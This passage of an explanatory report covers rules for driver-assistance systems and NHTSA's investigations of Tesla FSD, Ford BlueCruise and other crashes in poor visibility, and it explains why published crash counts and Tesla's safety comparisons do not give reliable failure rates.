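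Emergency braking is a partial exception, because a federal standard, FMVSS 127, sets performance requirements for it. The version NHTSA issued in 2024 applies to new light vehicles from September 2029. A car must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and at up to 100 km/h if the driver brakes but not hard enough. At higher speeds, up to about 145 km/h, the system must still brake but does not have to prevent the collision. The tests also cover pedestrians in the dark.

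The car in our fog case travels at 108 km/h, above both limits for avoiding a collision, and the standard's tests exclude fog. FMVSS 127 does require the system to detect malfunctions caused by an obstructed sensor and show a warning light. Like Regulation 171, it is more specific about a dirty sensor than about fog.

China published a draft mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, its term for Level 2, in September 2025 and proposed that it take effect in 2027. The draft distinguishes between assistance in a single lane, across several lanes and along a navigation route, and requires monitoring of the driver's hands and gaze. In January 2026, China's representative told the UNECE working group that the country was still developing its standard and following Regulation 171 closely. The mandatory standard that China released in July 2026 concerns autonomous driving systems. The Chinese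 and UN rules may differ in some details, since China's expert said in May that the concept of a "highway-like" road was incompatible with the country's road classification.

### Rules for the AI itself

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, suitable training data, human oversight and robustness. These requirements do not apply directly to vehicles under type-approval law, even if a neural network decides whether the car brakes. The European Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules under that law. A carmaker that trains its system on too few foggy images would therefore breach a training data requirement only if vehicle law contained one, and the main text of Regulation 171 does not mention training data.

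So far, UN work has addressed learned functions mainly through testing. UNECE's *Proposal for a Supplement* (2026), part of the package sent to the November vote, clarifies how to handle the repeatability of "non-rule-based" algorithms. Because learned detectors can respond inconsistently to similar inputs, two successful test runs provide less information about them than about a function that always responds the same way.

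In June 2026, UNECE also adopted a regulation for driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer must present a safety case and operate a safety management system. Regulation 171 also requires a safety management system, but it covers cars with a driver who can deal with what the car misses.

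## What crashes and defect investigations show

The defect investigation most relevant to sensor disturbances is NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies on cameras alone. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been examining how FSD performs in glare, fog and dust.

### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened a Preliminary Evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after receiving reports of four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of reduced visibility with FSD on. One car killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly caused an injury. The investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million cars. The fatal crash involved a 2021 Model Y and the other three involved Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the pedestrian had been helping at the scene of an earlier crash on an Arizona interstate, and that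 the sun was low at the time.

NHTSA first described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. By March 2026, it had narrowed the alleged defect to the degradation detection system, which may fail to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. The investigation is therefore mainly about the warning, so a car that failed to detect another vehicle but had warned its driver in time would not show this defect.

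On 18 March 2026, NHTSA replaced the evaluation with a more thorough Engineering Analysis, EA26002. According to the NHTSA document that opened it, the analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA also plans to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not say in its summary whether these additional crashes are among the nine.

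The records contain evidence of the sensor disturbance and, at least in the additional crashes, of the model error, but much less information about the drivers. NHTSA writes only that drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene. It is also unproven that an earlier warning would have prevented any of the crashes, because drivers can ignore warnings or respond to them wrongly.

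### The update that may have affected three crashes

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update but does not prove it.

Tesla later concluded that the update, if already installed, may have affected three of the nine crashes. This suggests that it would have made no difference in the other six. The analysis is Tesla's own, and "may have affected" is a weaker claim than "would have prevented". Even if the nine crashes were a random sample of all such crashes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the affected share would run from about 7 to 70 percent.

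NHTSA is also concerned about the updated system, so it does not treat the update as a solution. When it opened the Engineering Analysis, it did not yet know which cars had received the update.

### The questions of July 2026

NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 numbered requests on 2 July 2026. The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions, such as airborne particles or light sources, "that the vehicle cannot clear" and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition because wipers and headlights can deal with them. A crash with an unlit vehicle on a clear night might therefore not count, although the camera may have had too little contrast.

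The definition also counts fog only if it impairs the system. This is reasonable for finding crashes with a common cause, but not for calculating how often FSD fails in fog, which requires also counting the foggy drives on which nothing went wrong.

In several requests, NHTSA asks for quantities that an assessor would need for the fog case. These include the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and the time between each step from when visibility first drops to when the system switches itself off. If the system takes 3 seconds to recognise fog and 0.5 seconds to issue an alert, and the driver responds 2.7 seconds later, a car at 108 km/h travels 186 m into the fog before the driver acts.

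NHTSA asks about two versions of the detector, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each, it requests the alarm threshold, the size of the datasets and the number of examples with fog, glare or dust. It also requests counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, but does not explicitly ask for these counts by condition, so a good overall result could hide poor detection of a rare condition such as dust.

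Another request covers every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false alarms and needless braking in reduced visibility, and any resulting increase in missed cases. If Tesla raised a threshold to reduce false alarms, the change may also have delayed or suppressed real ones, but nothing public shows that this happened.

NHTSA asks about the 2024 switch to a yellow, silent "FSD Degraded" alert and whether drivers can dismiss alerts about poor visibility. For each crash, it also requests the number and type of such alerts and the time between the last one and the collision. These answers could show whether the less prominent alert played any part, since its design cannot have contributed to a crash in which the driver received no alert.

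One request is about a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers it relevant to how well Tesla understood the limits of using cameras alone, and wants the related emails, test records and safety assessments. Its contents are not public. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical scenario. The underlying tests would be far better evidence than the title, especially if Tesla ran the same drives with and without radar and counted both the collisions avoided and the false alarms added.

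The letter also lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether they are accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk replied to a post about trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Such statements could lead drivers to expect the car to handle the situation, and that expectation contributed to crashes in the Volvo experiments. It is not known whether any of the drivers in the nine crashes had read them.

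Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for some of them. By early December, no answers, recall or decision to close the investigation had become public.

NHTSA can close an Engineering Analysis without action or ask for a recall, which the manufacturer can contest, so the analysis itself is not a finding of defect. Even a recall does not prove that the remedy works. Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers, and four months later NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy was adequate. The agency had found crashes in cars that already had the remedy, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

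### Ignoring stationary vehicles and braking for nothing

Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-off Level 2 system for motorways, was active during two fatal crashes in early 2024. In each, a Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at night at more than 110 km/h. One person died in San Antonio, where a witness said the stopped car had no lights on. Two people died in Philadelphia, where prosecutors charged the Ford's driver with driving under the influence.

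When NHTSA upgraded its BlueCruise investigation in January 2025, it said that Ford's cruise control, by design, suppressed its response to stationary objects at 62 mph (100 km/h) and above to avoid reacting to false detections. This is the same compromise as discarding stationary radar echoes as clutter. The car in our fog case, at 108 km/h, would be above that speed.

Darkness was the likely disturbance for both camera and driver in these crashes. The cars may have failed to respond because of a rule that engineers chose, rather than an error by a trained model. Better recognition of stopped cars would not help if later software ignored them. Causes are also hard to separate in the Philadelphia case, where alcohol could explain why the driver did not brake, but not why the car did not. The design limit alone does not establish what caused either crash.

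In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the opposite error, needless braking, after 354 complaints in nine months about Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars that braked suddenly at motorway speed with cruise control on. The inquiry covered about 416,000 cars, and NHTSA knew of no resulting crashes or injuries when it began. Tesla had started removing radar from these models in 2021, but the timing does not prove that the removal caused the braking.

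In most complaints, nobody could identify the disturbance. A driver sees an empty road and feels the car brake, but only the car's data can show whether the software detected a false object, misjudged a real one or responded to a wrong speed limit. The driver can override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but the traffic behind has to react before then. NHTSA closed the inquiry in 2026. Neither opening nor closing an inquiry establishes whether the cars had a defect.

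The Ford and Tesla investigations concern opposite errors that depend on the same threshold, so a manufacturer that responds to complaints about one error should publish how the change affects the other.

### A warning in the last seconds

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed into a concrete barrier at motorway roadworks in the Chinese province of Anhui, and three people died. The car's driver assistance system had been steering and controlling speed at 116 km/h. The public timeline comes from Xiaomi's statement of 1 April 2025, not an independent accident report.

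According to Xiaomi, the system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. The driver took over about one second later, steering and pressing the brake pedal about a third of the way. The collision occurred two to four seconds after the warning. The last speed Xiaomi could confirm was 97 km/h.

The car recognised an obstacle and warned the driver, so this was not a silent failure, but the warning may have come too late. In two to four seconds, the car covered roughly 60 to 120 m. With a one-second reaction and full braking at 8 m/s², it would have needed about 97 m to stop. Whether the driver could have prevented the crash therefore depends on the exact timing, which the published timeline does not establish.

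Darkness and an unusual road layout may both have contributed. The driver responded faster than the average in the takeover studies, so inattention alone is not an adequate explanation, although Xiaomi also reported earlier warnings about distraction and hands off the wheel. It has not been established when the cameras could first have recognised the barrier, or whether stronger braking was possible in the confusion of the last second.

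### Naples and Fairfield

A truck overturned on Interstate 75 near Naples, Florida, on 31 May 2026 and blocked two lanes. A Tesla Model 3 hit the truck's underside and a man who had stopped to help. Three people died. Tesla reported the assistance status as "Verified Engaged" and the speed as 71 mph (114 km/h), according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, killing three*.

The underside of a truck is the kind of unfamiliar object that a detector may classify as background. However, the public report does not show whether the car detected the truck, whether it braked or what the driver was doing. The recorded speed may also date from some time before impact. Without the car's data, an assessor can list this crash only as a possible case of distribution shift.

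Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, and hit a parked Highway Patrol car, seriously injuring both officers inside. Cones, flares and flashing emergency lights marked the closure. The Tesla's 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on.

NDTV's *Sleeping Driver Using Tesla's Self-Driving Mode Crashes Into Police Car* (2026) states that the car was in FSD mode. As Digital Trends notes, investigators have not independently confirmed this, and the main evidence is the driver's statement. He may be right, but he injured two police officers and so has a reason to shift some of the blame to the car.

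If FSD was on, the system drove into a closed road, and driver monitoring did not wake the driver or stop the car in time. According to Tesla's manual, the camera-based monitoring does not work in poor light or when sunglasses hide the eyes, so a failure at midnight is plausible. Feldman and colleagues found that flashing lights disrupted the research detectors they tested, but nobody has shown that the lights affected this car. If FSD was off, the crash is mainly a case of a driver falling asleep and provides little evidence about learned functions beyond emergency braking. The car's data logs could show whether FSD was on.

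### Why crash reports give no failure rate

Most of the US figures come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes, mainly the more serious ones, if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash can therefore enter the data even if the driver switched the system off 25 seconds earlier and, at 30 m/s, drove the last 750 m without it. NHTSA's July letter uses a window of 15 seconds and UN Regulation 171 uses five, so counts based on the three windows are not comparable.

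The number of crashes Tesla reported per month rose 28 percent in four months, from 207 in May 2026 (Artvoice, *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month*) to 264 in September (UA.News). It reported 236 in July, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). If Tesla's customers also drove 28 percent farther with the systems on, the risk per kilometre did not change, but Tesla does not publish mileage that outsiders can check.

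The totals also depend on when reports arrive. The Naples crash happened in May but appeared among the September filings, so a record number of reports in one month doesn't necessarily mean that more crashes happened that month. NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Tesla has also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes these limits may have led to under-reporting in the reduced-visibility investigation.

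Artvoice reports that Tesla accounts for 85 percent of all US crash reports for driver assistance. This does not show that Teslas are more dangerous, because Tesla has many cars with such systems and they send data to the company, while some other manufacturers may learn of a crash only from a customer or the police. If two manufacturers each had 100 crashes, and one learned of 95 but the other of only 20, the first would submit 83 percent of the reports.

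Redactions remove much of the information needed to sort the crashes by cause. Tesla withheld the description of events in 99.9 percent of its 3,763 reports up to May, according to Artvoice, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. TechRadar reports that Tesla also withholds the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Autopilot or FSD was engaged, or whether the system missed a vehicle or braked late. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe further deaths that raise the same difficulty.

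The largest gap is the errors that drivers corrected. Digital Trends describes a driver who said that FSD did not slow down for a railway crossing in fog while a train was passing, and that he swerved at the last moment. Had he swerved earlier and told nobody, no public record would exist. The number of crashes known to investigators is

known crashes = M × w × N × q

where M is the distance driven in reduced visibility with the system on, w the number of dangerous errors per kilometre, N the share that drivers fail to correct, and q the share of the resulting crashes that investigators learn of. Two invented fleets show how little the product reveals about its factors.

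| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in reduced visibility | 90 million km | 18 million km |
| Dangerous errors | 900 | 360 |
| Share that drivers fail to correct | 1% | 10% |
| Crashes | 9 | 36 |
| Share of crashes known to investigators | 100% | 25% |
| Known crashes | 9 | 9 |

Both fleets have nine known crashes, but fleet B has 20 times as many crashes per kilometre. Its system makes only twice as many errors per kilometre, so most of the difference comes from the drivers.

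Dividing the nine known FSD crashes by 3.2 million cars would be just as misleading. Many of those cars may rarely use FSD, and few kilometres are driven in fog, glare or dust. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by visibility. Even a complete answer would therefore be enough to compare overall crash rates, but not to calculate the crash rate in fog.

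### Testing Tesla's safety comparison

Tesla bases its safety claims on the distance driven per major collision, one in which an airbag deploys. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives the company's North American figures, converted here from miles.

| Driving | Distance per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on | 8.2 to 9.2 million km |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 3.4 million km |
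| Tesla's estimate of the US average | 1.1 million km |

Tesla often describes this as seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. But manually driven Teslas already do three times better than that average, so much of the advantage comes from factors other than FSD, such as newer cars, emergency braking, different drivers or different ways of counting crashes. Teslas using FSD do 2.4 to 2.7 times better than manually driven Teslas.

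The comparison within Tesla's fleet is much better, because the cars are similar and Tesla records airbag deployments in both groups. It still does not account for where and when people use FSD. Suppose easy driving leads to one major collision per 10 million km and difficult driving leads to six, whether or not FSD is on.

| | Share of easy driving | Share of difficult driving | Distance per major collision |
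|---|---|---|---|
| FSD on | 95% | 5% | 8.0 million km |
| Manual | 60% | 40% | 3.3 million km |

In this invented example, FSD has no effect on safety but appears 2.4 times as safe. Some of Tesla's advantage may still be real, and the actual mix of driving may be much more similar than in the example. A fair test would compare trips on the same roads, in the same weather and at the same time of day, and would count crashes shortly after a driver takes over.

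Tesla has also published European results. According to Teslarati, they show that FSD is 3.5 times safer than manual driving in the Netherlands and has 4.1 times fewer collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features over more than 100 million km in five countries. If these were major collisions at the North American rate, 100 million km would produce about 12. The 95 percent confidence interval for a count of 12 is about 6 to 21, so the true rate could be roughly half or almost double the observed one. The same doubts about the mix of driving also apply to the European figures.

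Even a fair overall comparison would show little about safety in fog. Suppose 0.5 percent of the distance is driven in reduced visibility, where the collision rate is 20 times as high as elsewhere. This raises the overall rate by less than 10 percent, too little to change the comparison noticeably. A system can therefore be safer than manual driving on average and still be dangerous in the conditions that NHTSA is investigating.

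Tesla's figures also measure the driver and the system together. This is appropriate for judging whether assisted driving is safer on the road, but the collision rate could rise without any change in the software if drivers watched the road less.
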